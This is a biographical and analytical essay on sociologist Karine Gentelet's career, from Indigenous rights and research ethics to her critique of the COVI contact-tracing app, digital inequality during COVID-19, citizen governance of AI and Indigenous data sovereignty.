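# Karine Gentelet: a sociologist's career from Indigenous rights to artificial intelligence and social justice

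## Training in sociology and research on Indigenous rights

Karine Gentelet is a sociologist at the Université du Québec en Outaouais (UQO), a public university in western Quebec. For more than a decade she wrote mainly about the political and legal claims of Indigenous peoples in Canada. She later turned to artificial intelligence (AI), and from 2020 to 2022 she held a research chair on AI and social justice. She had already spent years studying who gets to define a people and who controls what outsiders write about it, and she then began to ask the same questions about data and algorithms.

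### Education and first posts

Her education is the least documented part of her public record. The University of Ottawa's profile page, *Karine Gentelet*, gives her the title of doctor but names no degree, university or thesis. Neither her April 2026 letter seeking a seat on an Amnesty International board (Amnistie internationale Canada francophone, 2026) nor the author's note to Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne's article on Indigenous digital data, *Stratégies des Premiers Peuples au Canada concernant les données numériques* (2021), mentions her studies. Where she trained, when she finished and what her doctoral thesis was about therefore remain unconfirmed. Her first major article, in 2005, dealt with the political claims of First Nations. It seems likely that her thesis did too, but that is a guess.

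The dates of her early posts are less clear than the places. A 2007 book came out through the Centre de recherche en droit public (CRDP), a law research centre at the Université de Montréal. The first edition of a research-ethics manual she co-edited, Gros-Louis Mchugh, Gentelet and Basile's *Boîte à outils des principes de la recherche en contextes autochtones* (copyright 2015), lists her at the same university without a job title. The later English edition, Gentelet, Basile and Gros-Louis McHugh's *Toolbox of research principles in an Aboriginal context* (2018), reprints the 2015 credits but gives UQO as her affiliation. She also signed a journal introduction from UQO's Department of Social Sciences in an issue dated 2016. This evidence is consistent with an appointment at UQO in about 2015. By 2021 she was an associate professor there, and she has since become a full professor. In 2021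 she was also still affiliated with the CRDP and was a researcher at CIERA, an inter-university centre for Indigenous studies.

### First Nations, collective rights and self-determination

Canadian law recognises three groups of Indigenous peoples: the First Nations, the Inuit of the Arctic, and the Métis, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent with their own culture. The First Nations have more than 600 communities, many of them on reserves, which are lands that the federal government holds for their use. Since 1876 the federal Indian Act has regulated much of life on reserves and defined who is legally an "Indian". Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne point out that Canada also keeps its files on Indigenous people apart from those on everyone else, in a separate administration under that Act.

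A collective right belongs to a group as a whole. If a First Nation holds title to a forest, the community decides together how to use it, and no member can sell a personal share. Individual rights do not protect what the group holds in common, because a government could extinguish it while treating every Indigenous person like every other citizen. Self-determination is the broader right of a people to decide its own political status and course of development. In Canada, Indigenous peoples who demand it usually want self-government within the country, with control over matters such as land and schooling, and seldom seek secession.

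The modern dispute took shape in 1969, when Pierre Trudeau's government proposed in a White Paper to repeal the Indian Act and end the separate legal status of Indians in the name of equality. Many First Nations leaders saw this as assimilation. In *Le nationalisme métis des années 1970 au Canada*, Kermoal traces to that moment a major Indigenous mobilisation organised around Harold Cardinal's book *The Unjust Society*. The federal government withdrew the proposal and agreed in 1973 to negotiate land claims. The Constitution recognised existing Aboriginal and treaty rights in 1982, and the federal government accepted self-government as an inherent right in a 1995 policy.

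Formal recognition of Indigenous rights did not resolve much in treaty negotiations. St-Hilaire's doctoral thesis in law, *La lutte pour la pleine reconnaissance des droits ancestraux* (2013), describes a federal policy of offering precisely defined rights in exchange for vague ancestral ones. Indigenous negotiators resent this exchange because they believe a treaty should fully recognize rights they already have.

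### The nation as a counter-hegemonic tool

A dispute over who sets the terms of discussion between the two sides underlies that quarrel. Gentelet's *Les revendications politiques des Premières Nations du Canada* (2005), published in the *Canadian Journal of Law and Society*, addresses this dispute. Its subtitle describes the concept of nation as a counter-hegemonic tool.

Hegemony, as the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci used the term, is rule that rests more on acceptance than on force. A dominant group's way of describing the world becomes common sense, even for the people it disadvantages. If everyone in Canada, including Indigenous people, spoke only of "Indians", "bands" and a disadvantaged minority, a request for better housing would sound reasonable and a claim to govern would sound absurd, without the police using any force. Counter-hegemony gives people a rival description of the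 same world to organise around.

Gentelet begins with how Indigenous groups became aware of their identity and collective power, and how they defined that identity through the concept of the nation. She treats this change as a determining factor in the evolution of their power relationship with the state. The federal government also changed its position on collective rights and modified some of the principles behind its policies, while the groups redefined their collective rights according to their own needs and political objectives. She concludes that the concept of nation has given them a form of counter-hegemony, which frees them from the state's domination and enables them to reach the political autonomy they seek.

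The word "nation" matters because a nation has a territory and institutions that predate the other party's arrival and can expect to negotiate as an equal, whereas a minority asks a government for accommodation. A nation's claim concerns what it may decide now. Under the test that the Supreme Court of Canada set out in *Van der Peet* (1996), judges instead examine what a people used to do, because an Aboriginal right must rest on a practice integral to the group's distinctive culture before contact with Europeans.

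In a compatible account, the political theorist Dalie Giroux writes that Indigenous politicians and activists have appropriated the institutional word "nation" and say "our nations" when they confront those in power directly. The country's main Indigenous organisation calls itself the Assembly of First Nations, and the demand for "nation-to-nation" relations with Canada follows from the same usage.

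But the word belonged to the state first, which supports a less hopeful reading. Natacha Gagné (2022), who compares Māori and Tahitian politics, finds that essentialist rhetoric, which treats a culture as a fixed essence, is hard to escape, and she extends the point to Indigenous peoples in Canada. She argues that this rhetoric comes from deep structures that the colonial order put in place and the modern state took over and sometimes reinforced. Because the state controls access to statuses and rights, it partly determines which kinds of identity politics are possible. If she is right, a people that claims rights as a nation still has to look like one in ways that officials and judges will accept.

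The word "nation" can also hide differences among those who use it. Kermoal argues that the First Nations' response to the White Paper overshadowed a rising Métis nationalism and left the false impression that First Nations and Métis had the same concerns.

Gentelet seems right that the concept changed what Indigenous groups could ask for. Gagné's argument is compatible with this, since she says that the state only partly sets the limits. The claim that the concept released these groups from domination is much harder to sustain, because eight years after the article, St-Hilaire was still describing negotiations in which the federal side decided what kind of right to offer. Gentelet kept the idea, and in 2021 she and Bahary-Dionne again used "counter-hegemonic", this time to describe projects in which Indigenous groups collect data to map and defend their territories.

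### Settlement and land

Gentelet's next large study examined how settlement under state policy had affected daily life among two formerly nomadic peoples, the Innu and the Atikamekw. She published it in 2007 with Alain Bissonnette and the Quebec sociologist Guy Rocher as *La sédentarisation : effets et suites chez des Innus et des Atikamekw*. The Innu, the larger of the two peoples, number more than 14,700 in Quebec, according to Dionne's *The Montagnais*, an archived federal page that uses an older name for them. They live in nine communities from the North Shore of the Saint Lawrence to Lac Saint-Jean.

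Gentelet, Bissonnette and Rocher found that settling in villages began a new kind of relationship between the Innu and their territory, in which the land became less central to social organisation. On Nitassinan, the Innu ancestral land, the demands of survival had shaped how people grouped into clans and lived together. Village life removed those demands. Government decided where to put the villages, and outside professionals designed them like North American suburbs, with streets and detached houses, for people who had never needed a tradition of permanent building.

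In *Discours innu sur la maison*, Charest (2017) draws on missionary archives, published works and interviews from four Innu communities, and describes what the Innu say about the house as culturally ambivalent.

Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne note that colonial observers also took nomadism as proof that nobody occupied the land, and used this to justify giving it to settlers, whom they judged better able to make it productive. Answering that argument requires explaining how a people can hold land without fencing it or living on it all year round. A set of articles on land law in the journal *Recherches amérindiennes au Québec* addressed this question. Gentelet wrote the introduction, *Le droit foncier en regard des réalités autochtones* (2016), with two law professors, Jeremy Webber of the University of Victoria and Pierre Noreau of the Université de Montréal.

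The articles were the last publication of the programme "Peuples autochtones et gouvernance" (Indigenous peoples and governance), which ran from 2006 to 2013 with thirty-five researchers and almost a hundred students, Indigenous and non-Indigenous. Gentelet and colleagues write that, until then, legal scholars had tended to reduce Indigenous law to the Indian Act, a federal statute about Indigenous people. They call this a colonialist fiction because it denied that these peoples had complex legal systems of their own before and after colonisation. They credit the programme's fieldwork with opening legal research to Indigenous legal traditions, which they describe as a turning point in Quebec. They were close to the programme, and an outsider might judge it less favourably. They do not say which of its projects Gentelet worked on.

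Étienne Le Roy, a French legal anthropologist, had used research in West Africa to build a model of how people appropriate and use land. In the articles, he, Sylvie Vincent and Jacques Leroux applied it to the Innu and the Algonquin. In *Représentations d'espaces et droits territoriaux autochtones chez les Premières Nations du Canada* (2016), Le Roy explains that he joined the programme to try to break the impasse over First Nations' territorial claims. The model distinguishes five ways of representing space, any of which may occur in many different communities. If a court knows only one of them, such as land as a measured parcel with an owner, it will not recognise the others as claims to land.

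Gentelet and colleagues admit that the approach was risky, because Indigenous cultures are usually considered unique and West Africa is far from Lac Saint-Jean, but they argue that the representations of space do overlap. They also rely on legal pluralism, the hypothesis that several legal orders coexist in a colonial setting and inevitably influence one another. This hypothesis is somewhat at odds with the 2005 article. If the two orders have influenced each other for centuries, an Indigenous concept of nation or land is unlikely to be entirely independent of the state's, which is close to what Gagné argues.

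### Amnesty International

Throughout these years Gentelet was also active in Amnesty International, beginning in 2007 according to the University of Ottawa. In the letter published by Amnistie internationale Canada francophone, she writes that she served on that section's board as secretary from 2009 to 2012, vice-president in 2012, and president from 2012 to 2019. In 2016 she took part in a mission to assess another national section that had structural governance problems, and from 2018 to 2021 she belonged to an international working group on the movement's governance.

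This work was mostly running an organisation. In the letter she lists posts but no campaigns, so it is hard to tell how far she shaped what the section said about Indigenous rights. Her seven years as president gave her long practice with the question of who takes part in decisions and by what procedure, which she returns to in her later work.

### Research ethics

Gentelet also wrote about the ethics of research in her own profession. She co-edited a research-ethics toolbox that collects articles, research protocols and guidelines for scholars and for the communities they study. It grew out of a special issue of the journal *Éthique publique* and her friendship with her co-editors, Suzy Basile of the Université du Québec en Abitibi-Témiscamingue and Nancy Gros-Louis McHugh of the First Nations of Quebec and Labrador Health and Social Services Commission.

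Each editor explains in the introduction how she came to the subject. Basile, who is Atikamekw, found a photograph of her grandparents in a book; someone had taken it without their knowledge and published it without their consent. Gros-Louis McHugh came to the subject through a First Nations health survey that produced the OCAP principles, under which First Nations own, control, have access to and possess information about themselves. Gentelet is concerned with what university procedure leaves out. She sees ethics as "a long-term relationship and commitment" between researchers, individuals and communities. She writes that grants and publishing deadlines can be intolerable for peoples who have decided to take charge of their own research.

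A thesis she supervised at UQO with Dimitri della Faille illustrates the practice. Bustamante Rivera (2019) carried out a collaborative study with Mashteuiatsh, an Innu community on Lac Saint-Jean, and used "we" and "our" throughout because the study also belonged to the community. In the acknowledgements, Bustamante Rivera thanks staff of the community's government and describes the research as a small contribution to their work towards self-determination.

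Not every project can be done this way. The anthropologist Marie-Pierre Bousquet observes that researchers in Indigenous studies are informally encouraged to work collaboratively, and asks whether this is always possible. Gentelet's own definition adds to the difficulty because it calls for a long-term relationship, and a doctoral student's few years of funding may not be enough even to begin one. A community may also be divided or have other priorities. Gentelet's remarks on grants and deadlines suggest that she would blame much of the problem on how universities organise research, and would change that before lowering the standard.

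The editors revised the toolbox in 2018, with a federal research grant that also paid for teaching materials, and again in 2021. The 2021 edition, Basile, Gros-Louis McHugh and Gentelet's *Boîte à outils des principes de la recherche en contexte autochtone*, included interviews with academics about their collaborations. The 2018 revision added sections on the protection of cultural heritage and on open data, which anyone may reuse. Both were growing concerns for Indigenous organisations, and Gentelet and colleagues wanted to help communities make informed decisions about them. Open data is a problem for a people that has just won some control over research, because the community loses control of data once anyone may reuse them. This problem leads directly to Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to control data about their members, lands and cultures.

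## The move to digital technology and AI, up to 2020

Gentelet was writing about AI within two years of the toolbox's 2018 revision. She described this change in a January 2022 interview with the computer scientists Serge Abiteboul and Claire Mathieu for Binaire, a popular computing blog at *Le Monde*. According to OBVIA's *For a citizen governance of algorithms*, she recounted the path to her chair, argued that the social sciences need a place in the development of AI, and described a form of governance that would reduce AI's harm to society.

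Her publications and posts suggest a gradual move. In 2016 she introduced articles on Indigenous land law. In 2019 she took on a project about marginalized groups and AI and attended a summer school on AI in New Delhi. She began writing about a particular technology in 2020, with the pandemic. She also kept writing about Indigenous peoples, including a 2021 article with Bahary-Dionne on First Peoples and digital data.

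Gentelet's concern with Indigenous data may have widened into a concern with everyone's data, or she may have taken up new partnerships as they opened. The dates fit both explanations equally well, but the wording of her research plan for the chair, in Chaire Abeona-ENS-OBVIA's *Karine Gentelet, nouvelle titulaire de la Chaire Abeona* (2020), favours the first. She attributes unfair power relations to "dominant hegemonic structures" or to colonisation, which is the vocabulary of her 2005 article on First Nations.

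### The Cyberjustice Laboratory and Obvia

The 2019 project belongs to the Cyberjustice Laboratory, a Montreal research centre on technology and justice. In *Introduction*, Benyekhlef defines cyberjustice as both the use of information technology to resolve disputes, in and out of court, and the digital networks that link everyone involved in a case. The Laboratory's partnership ACT (Autonomy through Cyberjustice Technologies) has at least sixteen sub-projects and brings researchers together with public institutions, community groups and businesses.

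Gentelet led sub-project 11, on the empowerment of marginalized peoples, from 2019 to 2024. According to the Cyberjustice Laboratory, the project started from the risk that new technology in the justice system will neglect the vulnerability of some of its users. For instance, an online claim form that helps someone with a laptop and a quiet room may be too hard to complete for someone who reads with difficulty and shares a library computer. The team planned a worldwide inventory of studies on how digital technology and AI can protect and empower marginalized groups, followed by a best-practice guide for those groups and the public sector. The guide appeared in 2023. The project had six academic partners, three institutional partners and four from what the Laboratory calls the social sector.

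Protection and empowerment can conflict, because experts can protect a group by finding harms and asking a court or legislature to stop them without the group deciding anything. Some of the sub-project's researchers worked this way. Jane Bailey and Carissa Mathen, for example, assessed how Canadian criminal law responds to technology-facilitated violence against women and girls. Gentelet was more interested in what the groups do for themselves. In *Digital technology and artificial intelligence as a tool for social justice*, she and two research assistants, Mathieu and Bahary-Dionne, ask how underrepresented communities interact with AI and digital technologies to pursue their own goals.

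The New Delhi summer school was about human-centred AI, an approach in which designers start from people's needs instead of from what the technology can do. The network HCI Across Borders (HCI stands for human-computer interaction) organised it under the title "Expanding the Horizons of Human-Centered AI". The Laboratory lists a blog post with the equivalent French title under Gentelet's name and the year 2020, but her student collaborator wrote the English post. That post, *Expanding the Horizons of Human-Centered AI* (Bahary-Dionne, 2019), describes sixteen presentations on subjects that included AI design, human-centred machine learning and the relation between AI and the common good. The aim was to compare different perspectives on human-centred AI and on its opportunities and difficulties. The post is better evidence of whom Gentelet associated with in 2019 than of her own position on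 AI.

By September 2020, Gentelet was co-leading Obvia's research theme on international relations, humanitarian action and human rights, a field she knew from Amnesty International. This was her first leading role at Obvia, though it is unclear when she began. Obvia had more than 220 researchers at the time. In March 2020, it had received an exceptional grant from Quebec's public research fund to study the digital tools that governments and companies were using against COVID-19. Most of what Gentelet wrote that year came out of this work.

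### The COVI app

In the spring of 2020, Mila, Montreal's AI institute, proposed a contact-tracing phone app called COVI. Public health workers normally trace contacts by asking an infected person whom they have met and then calling those people, which is slow and depends on memory. Mila (2020) presented automatic tracing as a way to reduce the cost of manual tracing and overcome several of its difficulties.

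Most tracing apps were binary, in that phones that came close to each other exchanged Bluetooth signals, and if one owner later tested positive, the others received a warning. Maharaj and Bengio (2021), two of COVI's designers, call their alternative proactive tracing because it also uses information such as symptoms and existing health problems, so it does not have to wait for a test.

A COVI user would enter details such as age, sex, occupation, illnesses and any new symptoms. The phone would record how near it came to other phones and for how long. A machine-learning model on the phone would combine this information with risk estimates from contacts' phones to calculate how likely the user was to be infected, when the infection might have happened and how contagious the user would be on each day. The phone would then send its revised estimate to recent contacts' phones every day for two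 weeks. If a woman reported a cough on Tuesday, people she had met on Sunday could receive advice before she booked a test. COVI would show users recommendations approved by health authorities but not the risk score, because its designers feared that a number alone would provoke counterproductive behaviour.

Users could separately agree to send data to a central server without their names attached. These data would train the model and, once aggregated, inform public health. A nonprofit that neither Mila nor the state controlled would manage the data.

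Gentelet responded publicly almost at once to the white paper Mila released on 18 May 2020. Two days after its release, the Cyberjustice Laboratory posted a notice of her article in the newspaper *La Presse*. The title, "Surveillance numérique : de réels risques pour nos droits fondamentaux", states its thesis that digital surveillance poses real risks to fundamental rights.

Obvia's researchers had met Yoshua Bengio, Mila's scientific director, on 8 May. They delivered a first opinion on 3 June and a second version, with his replies set beside their criticisms, on 18 June. The Laboratory lists this analysis under the names of Benoît Dupont, Gentelet and Pierre-Luc Déziel. But *Analyse sur l’application de notification de contacts COVI* (Langlois, 2020) lists Lyse Langlois, Obvia's director, and three others as authors, and Gentelet as one of fifteen contributors. It is unclear which passages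 she wrote, although those on marginalized groups and Indigenous data are very close to her other work.

Langlois and the other contributors neither endorsed nor rejected COVI. They praised Mila for publishing its design, for doing a privacy assessment that Canadian law did not require, and for refusing to nudge people into using the app. They thought the model was well designed on paper, but Mila had tested it only in simulations, and Bengio agreed that a real trial still had to confirm the results.

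Their most serious technical objection was that COVI relied on Bluetooth, which was not designed to measure distance. Walls, furniture and the way someone holds a phone all change the signal. Yet distance strongly affects the risk of transmission, which a study in *The Lancet* had put at about 13 per cent within one metre and 3 per cent beyond it. Bengio answered that COVI would combine many uncertain measurements into a graded warning, whereas a binary app might send someone into quarantine because of a single bad measurement. In simulation, he said, COVI led to fewer quarantines than binary tracing. This is a good reply if the errors are random, but a weaker one if they come from the setting, as the contributors suspected, because two neighbours whose phones connect through a thin wall will produce the same error every night.

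The two sides also disagreed about how many people had to use the app. Simulations of binary tracing suggested about 60 per cent of the population would need it for each infected person to infect, on average, fewer than one other. Bengio replied that this figure did not apply to COVI, which could produce useful warnings for whole neighbourhoods even with far fewer users. Yet 23 per cent of Quebecers had no smartphone. The share was 45 per cent among workers earning less than $20,000 a year and 65 per cent among people aged 75 and over, and the virus was hitting some of these groups hardest.

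Bengio pointed out that COVI's management included a human rights lawyer responsible for involving vulnerable populations, and that the designers planned to check whether the model worked equally well for these groups. The contributors welcomed the lawyer but said that an expert could not replace direct consultation, which had to begin before the technology existed and on terms that the developers did not set alone. First Peoples with their own data sovereignty practices might refuse the app altogether, and the white paper did not clearly explain how Mila would work with them. It also did not address the stigma an entire district could face if the app marked it as a hot spot.

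They also described an attack that needed little skill or money. Someone could alter a copy of the app to log the time and place of each encounter, and then in effect receive daily updates on the health of a neighbour or colleague. Mila had acknowledged in its white paper that technology alone could not prevent this.

The contributors disagreed among themselves about the nonprofit. Some saw it as the best protection against a state that might track its citizens, and others found it strange to take the management of a pandemic away from an elected government. They did agree on four recommendations:

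- a public debate, with civil society and community groups, before any government approved or rejected a tracing app;
- an independent audit of the app's usefulness;
- a pilot project with criteria for success fixed in advance;
- a committee independent of Mila to decide how the nonprofit should be run and who should sit on it.

COVI never reached the public. Health is a provincial responsibility in Canada, so each province could have developed its own app, as Gambs (2021) notes in *Approches canadiennes et québécoises au traçage de contact*. The federal government instead promoted COVID Alert, a simpler binary app that Ontario began using on 31 July 2020. In August, a committee of Quebec's National Assembly reported that almost all the experts it had heard had reservations about such tools, but Quebec adopted COVID Alert on 6 October.

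COVID Alert gives some idea of how an app of this kind would have fared. *Public Perspectives on Exposure Notification Apps* (Pomey, 2022) reports that 43 per cent of 959 people surveyed in Quebec in the spring of 2021 had downloaded COVID Alert. Most of those who hadn't downloaded it said that they met few people or doubted that it worked. This supports the contributors' doubts about adoption, but only a trial could have shown whether COVI's predictions would have been accurate.

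### Health and digital inequality

Between April and August 2020, Gentelet worked with Bahary-Dionne on a broader study, *Les angles morts des réponses technologiques à la pandémie de COVID-19* (Bahary-Dionne and Gentelet, 2020). They published it on 29 September, shortly after Gentelet took up the chair. The pair chose to focus on inequality, whereas most critics of pandemic technology had written about privacy. They criticised researchers for studying unequal health and unequal access to technology separately, and so missing the people for whom each made the other worse.

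They divide digital inequality into three levels. The most familiar is access to equipment and the Internet. Only 57 per cent of older Quebecers with incomes under $20,000 had a connection at home. The second is use, because two people with the same connection may differ greatly in how well they can find health information or recognise a fraud. The third is data, because people who leave few digital traces, or whose lives do not fit the categories on a form, barely appear in the databases that officials and AI systems rely on.

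The inequalities reinforce each other. Poorer people have worse health on average, are more likely to hold jobs that expose them to infection, and are less likely to be online. When a government moves health advice, benefit claims and medical appointments to the Internet, being offline becomes a health risk, and people who fall ill can lose the income that would have paid for a computer. Community organisations usually help, but many were themselves short of money, volunteers and digital skills.

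Montréal-Nord, a poor and ethnically diverse borough, is their main case. On 29 July 2020 it had 3,083 confirmed cases per 100,000 people, compared with an average of 1,381. Many residents had used the Internet in public libraries, which were now closed. When local politicians complained that people did not know where to get tested, the regional health authority answered that the opening hours and locations were on its website. Up to 30 per cent of residents had no regular Internet access, and some were more comfortable in Creole or Arabic than in French.

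The example illustrates well how a service can miss the people who need it most. Montréal-Nord also had cramped housing and many health workers, so we cannot tell from it how many infections digital exclusion caused. Bahary-Dionne and Gentelet rely on other people's research, much of it American, and do not try to measure the effect. Each link in their argument is plausible and most are supported by evidence, but the size of the combined effect is unknown.

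By this argument, tracing apps carry two opposite risks. People without a recent smartphone are missing from the system, so a model like COVI's would have little data on how the virus spread among them. Poor people who have the app may receive too many warnings, because Bluetooth cannot detect the masks, plexiglass screens or walls that protect them. In Singapore, migrant workers in crowded dormitories accounted for more than 90 per cent of cases, and the national tracing app was of little use to them. The app had begun as voluntary for citizens, but the government then asked a group of migrants, the people with the least power to refuse, to wear more intrusive Bluetooth bracelets.

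More data would not necessarily solve the problem. Bahary-Dionne and Gentelet describe an algorithm in American hospitals that selected patients for extra care based on their past health spending. White patients spent more than equally ill Black patients, so the algorithm ranked them as sicker. Full records for every patient would not have corrected this error, which came from treating spending as a measure of need. Bahary-Dionne and Gentelet therefore draw on a second wave of research on algorithmic accountability. Earlier researchers had mainly tried to correct a system's biases, while supporters of the second wave ask whether the system should exist at all and who should decide.

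They still want governments to collect data on race and income, because officials cannot otherwise see who is falling ill. Such data can also stigmatise the people described, so they want those people and the organisations that work with them to help interpret the figures. They recommend posters and personal phone calls for people who are offline, and modest tools, such as ones that help people in quarantine meet basic needs. Above all, they want the people affected to help decide whether a technology is a suitable response before anyone builds it.

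Mila's designers could fairly object that consultation takes time while the virus spreads. They had involved health authorities since late March and had a white paper ready by mid-May. Bahary-Dionne and Gentelet reply that an emergency is no reason to lower scientific or democratic standards, and that people who distrust an app will avoid it, or even avoid being tested. This reply is convincing for an app that depends on millions of volunteers, but would be less so for a tool that works without public cooperation, such as a model for allocating hospital beds, where a delay could cause deaths and trust would matter less to the result.

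## The chair on AI and social justice, 2020 to 2022

In her pandemic studies, Gentelet repeatedly asked who should decide whether a technology is acceptable, and the chair let her work on that question directly. The École normale supérieure (ENS), a highly selective university in Paris, inaugurated the chair with its own foundation and the Abeona Foundation on 18 September 2019, according to the ENS Foundation's *Social Justice and Artificial Intelligence Chair*. Abeona funds the chair. It sponsors research on fairness in AI and brings business leaders and policymakers together with researchers and data specialists. Obvia is the chair's Quebec partner.

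Each year the partners invite a scholar to study AI and social justice, hold seminars and public events, and get to know researchers in Paris and Quebec. The first was Kate Crawford of the AI Now Institute in New York, which studies the social effects of AI. On 9 September 2020 the Chaire Abeona-ENS-OBVIA announced that Gentelet had won the competition to succeed her for 2020-2021. Gentelet was also to be a visiting professor at Université Laval in Quebec City.

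She ended up staying until 2022, according to Obvia's *Social Justice and Artificial Intelligence Chair 2020-2022*. There seems to be no public explanation for the extension. The pandemic is the obvious guess, since the post depended on meeting people in two countries, which was hard to do properly in the winter of 2020-2021. Obvia's *Dr. Sasha Luccioni appointed Chair, Social Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the later holders as the law professor Anne-Sophie Hulin of the Université de Sherbrooke and Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental impact at the company Hugging Face.

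### Citizen governance

Gentelet's project for the chair was about "citizen governance to reverse invisibility in algorithms and discrimination in their uses". A group is invisible when a system's data or design leaves it out. Discrimination can come later, when an institution uses the system in a way that disadvantages the group.

Her premise is that researchers often measure how AI helps or harms such groups but rarely ask how the groups could take part in governing it, and that few study the solutions these groups have already worked out. She argues that people affected by a technology very probably have different needs and worries from the governments and companies that deploy it. They also have what she calls experiential knowledge, which comes from living with the results, but developers build and deploy these systems without it.

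She concludes from this that the people a technology affects first should have a part in governing it. She also concludes that their participation is fundamental to limiting and controlling bias, from the design of a system to its use. In both cases she wants them "not only consulted, but included".

The democratic argument does not depend on the practical one, because even a perfectly accurate system could wrong people who had no say in whether to adopt it. But the claim about bias is empirical, and Gentelet's research plan offers no evidence for it. The American hospital algorithm that she and Bahary-Dionne described in 2020, which used medical spending to measure need, is a useful test. A patient who puts off appointments because she cannot take time off work knows that low spending does not prove good health, and could have said so before anyone chose that measure. But she had no way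 to see that the algorithm ranked Black patients too low across whole hospitals, which researchers discovered by comparing its scores with medical records. Participation is therefore good for questioning what a system measures and whether it should exist, but finding out whom it fails usually takes an audit. Gentelet's position does not rule out audits, and a citizens' body with the power to order one would have both kinds of knowledge.

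The project had two parts. In one, her team studied what a regulatory framework would need to respect the rights of users and of people affected by AI, and how consultation works in practice. In the other, they studied local initiatives in which groups use AI for their own ends and set up their own ways of governing it. Gentelet, Mathieu and Bahary-Dionne also examined these initiatives in a separate study. The team aimed to derive principles of participation that others could use. Léa Saint-Raymond coordinated the research, and the team included a postdoctoral researcher, Doaa Abu Elyounes, and three students from knowledge transfer, anthropology and law.

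Gentelet expected governments to rely more on technology after the pandemic, either to make democratic exchanges easier or to save money. The wish to save money is a problem for her project, because a government that adopts AI to cut costs has a reason to skip proper consultation, which is slow and expensive.

By January 2022, she was presenting the idea to readers interested in computing, in an interview with Binaire. The interview's French title, as OBVIA gives it, is a call for citizen governance of algorithms. She later set out detailed rules for participation in a report with Anna Rurka.

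### Social justice as a blind spot

In June 2021 Gentelet and Sandrine Lambert, a doctoral student in anthropology on her team, published an article in French for a general audience in *La Conversation*. Its title describes social justice as the blind spot of the AI revolution. Gentelet and Lambert open by describing public feeling about AI as swinging between ethical dilemmas and overwhelming enthusiasm, and they ask whether people have lost sight of social justice. The ENS publishes these opening lines under Gentelet's name.

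Gentelet uses "social justice" to mean more than fairness in an algorithm. Suppose a city buys face-recognition cameras that identify people of every skin colour equally well and installs them only in poor districts. The software would pass a test for equal accuracy, even though only people in those districts would be under surveillance. An engineer can correct unequal error rates, but someone else decided where to put the cameras, probably without the residents' involvement.

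In *Social Justice*, Gentelet and Lambert (2021) try to explain why participation and social justice seem to have so little presence in the deployment of AI. They write that digital technologies miss many groups, some because they are already socially marginalized and others because their needs are not a priority.

These are different problems. A group on the margins of society may be missing from the data because it leaves few digital traces, as Bahary-Dionne and Gentelet had found with older and poorer Quebecers, and better data would help. But developers may also know about a group's needs and not make them a priority. A company might have enough recordings of a minority language to build a speech-recognition system but decide not to because too few customers would pay for it. More data would not change that decision, and neither would a public meeting unless the speakers had some influence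 over the budget. "Blind spot" is a rather generous term for this second problem, because it implies that the company failed to notice a need it had decided not to meet.

The Montreal Declaration for responsible AI (2018) is a partial counterexample to Gentelet and Lambert's criticism that participation is missing, because it came out of workshops with several hundred citizens and experts. But the participants discussed general principles and had no say over any particular product, so the criticism still largely holds.

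Gentelet wrote a second popular article that year, with Lily-Cannelle Mathieu, for *The Conversation Canada*. It appeared on 23 November 2021 and explains how AI systems reproduce and amplify racism.

### Indigenous data sovereignty

Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne's academic article of May 2021 is much more specific about what control by an affected group could look like. It came from the exploratory phase of a five-year project on how marginalized groups use digital technology and AI to improve their access to justice. Between May 2019 and March 2020, the researchers searched Google in French and English for initiatives by and for such groups, followed the links they found, and added others from the academic literature. They do not name any of the initiatives because they had not yet made research agreements with the communities behind them. This is consistent with Gentelet's views on research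 ethics, but it means that nobody else can check their classification of the initiatives.

Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne sort their findings into eight strategies, and most initiatives use more than one. Some groups document injustices that the state records badly or not at all, counter their own erasure from official data, or draw maps that contradict the official ones. Others watch the institutions that collect data about them, or encrypt their own data against surveillance. Some teach people how to use data, and some take part in designing systems, with developers facilitating instead of making the decisions. The eighth strategy is data sovereignty.

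Explorers, Indian agents, prospectors and academics long collected information about Indigenous peoples, and Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne argue that colonial powers used it to take control of people and land. Advocates of Indigenous data sovereignty therefore want Indigenous peoples to have authority over their data at every stage. A people should help decide what to count and how to define it, and should be able to hold those who use the data to account. A right to inspect a finished database would come too late, because someone else would already have chosen the categories.

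The census shows why categories matter. Statistics Canada's definitions long failed to capture the identities of Indigenous people in cities. They left out people who consider themselves Indigenous but have no formal tie to a reserve, including Métis whose origins the Indian Act does not recognise. Some communities also refuse to take part in the census to assert their political sovereignty. Officials and researchers still use the incomplete results.

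Refusing has a cost, then. A community that keeps its data from the state may also disappear from the figures on which the state bases its policies. The way out is to collect the data itself and share them on its own terms, which is what the OCAP principles are for. First Nations organisations began developing these in the early 2000s and completed them in 2014, by Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne's account. There are four:

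- Ownership: a community owns the information about it collectively.
- Control: it can decide what happens at every stage, from the research question to publication.
- Access: it can see its data wherever someone else holds them, and can decide who else may.
- Possession: it has physical custody of the data.

The other OCAP principles are hard to enforce without possession. If a university keeps a First Nation's health survey on its own server, the community may formally own the data and still have to ask for a copy. OCAP is a First Nations standard, so it does not settle the matter for the Inuit and the Métis, whom Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne include in the term "First Peoples".

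Their clearest example is the research protocol that the Assembly of First Nations Quebec-Labrador published in 2014. Under the protocol, a university team that wants to study diabetes in a First Nation, for example, first makes a formal agreement with the community about how to collect and produce the data. The community is an equal partner in the research. It sets its own conditions, says how it will keep control of the data, and must consent and take an active part at each stage, including analysis and publication. Some communities now allow only research that supports local action or Indigenous institutions.

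Such protocols work because they are enforced. Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne write that Indigenous organisations now impose them in almost every discipline that collects data on First Peoples, and that the main agencies funding university research support their use. A researcher who ignores a community's conditions may therefore lose a grant. But the protocols generally cover only university and public-sector research. A social media company collecting data from the same community does not need a research grant, and the article describes no comparable way to put pressure on it.

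In the last, more philosophical part of the article, Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne draw on Indigenous thinkers for whom a human being is one entity among many and exists through relations with animals, land, water and ancestors. A relation is legitimate if it is reciprocal and can be repeated indefinitely. For example, hunters who take what they need and respect the seasons leave enough game for the following year. If data about people are also part of this web of relations, they never become a separate resource, and whoever uses them has continuing obligations to the people they came from.

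Privacy law usually stops applying once data are truly anonymous, because no individual can be harmed. On the relational view, a company that trained a model on anonymous recordings of a community's elders would still owe the community something in return. This view seems right for at least some harms, since an anonymous map can stigmatise an entire district, as Obvia's researchers had pointed out about the COVI app.

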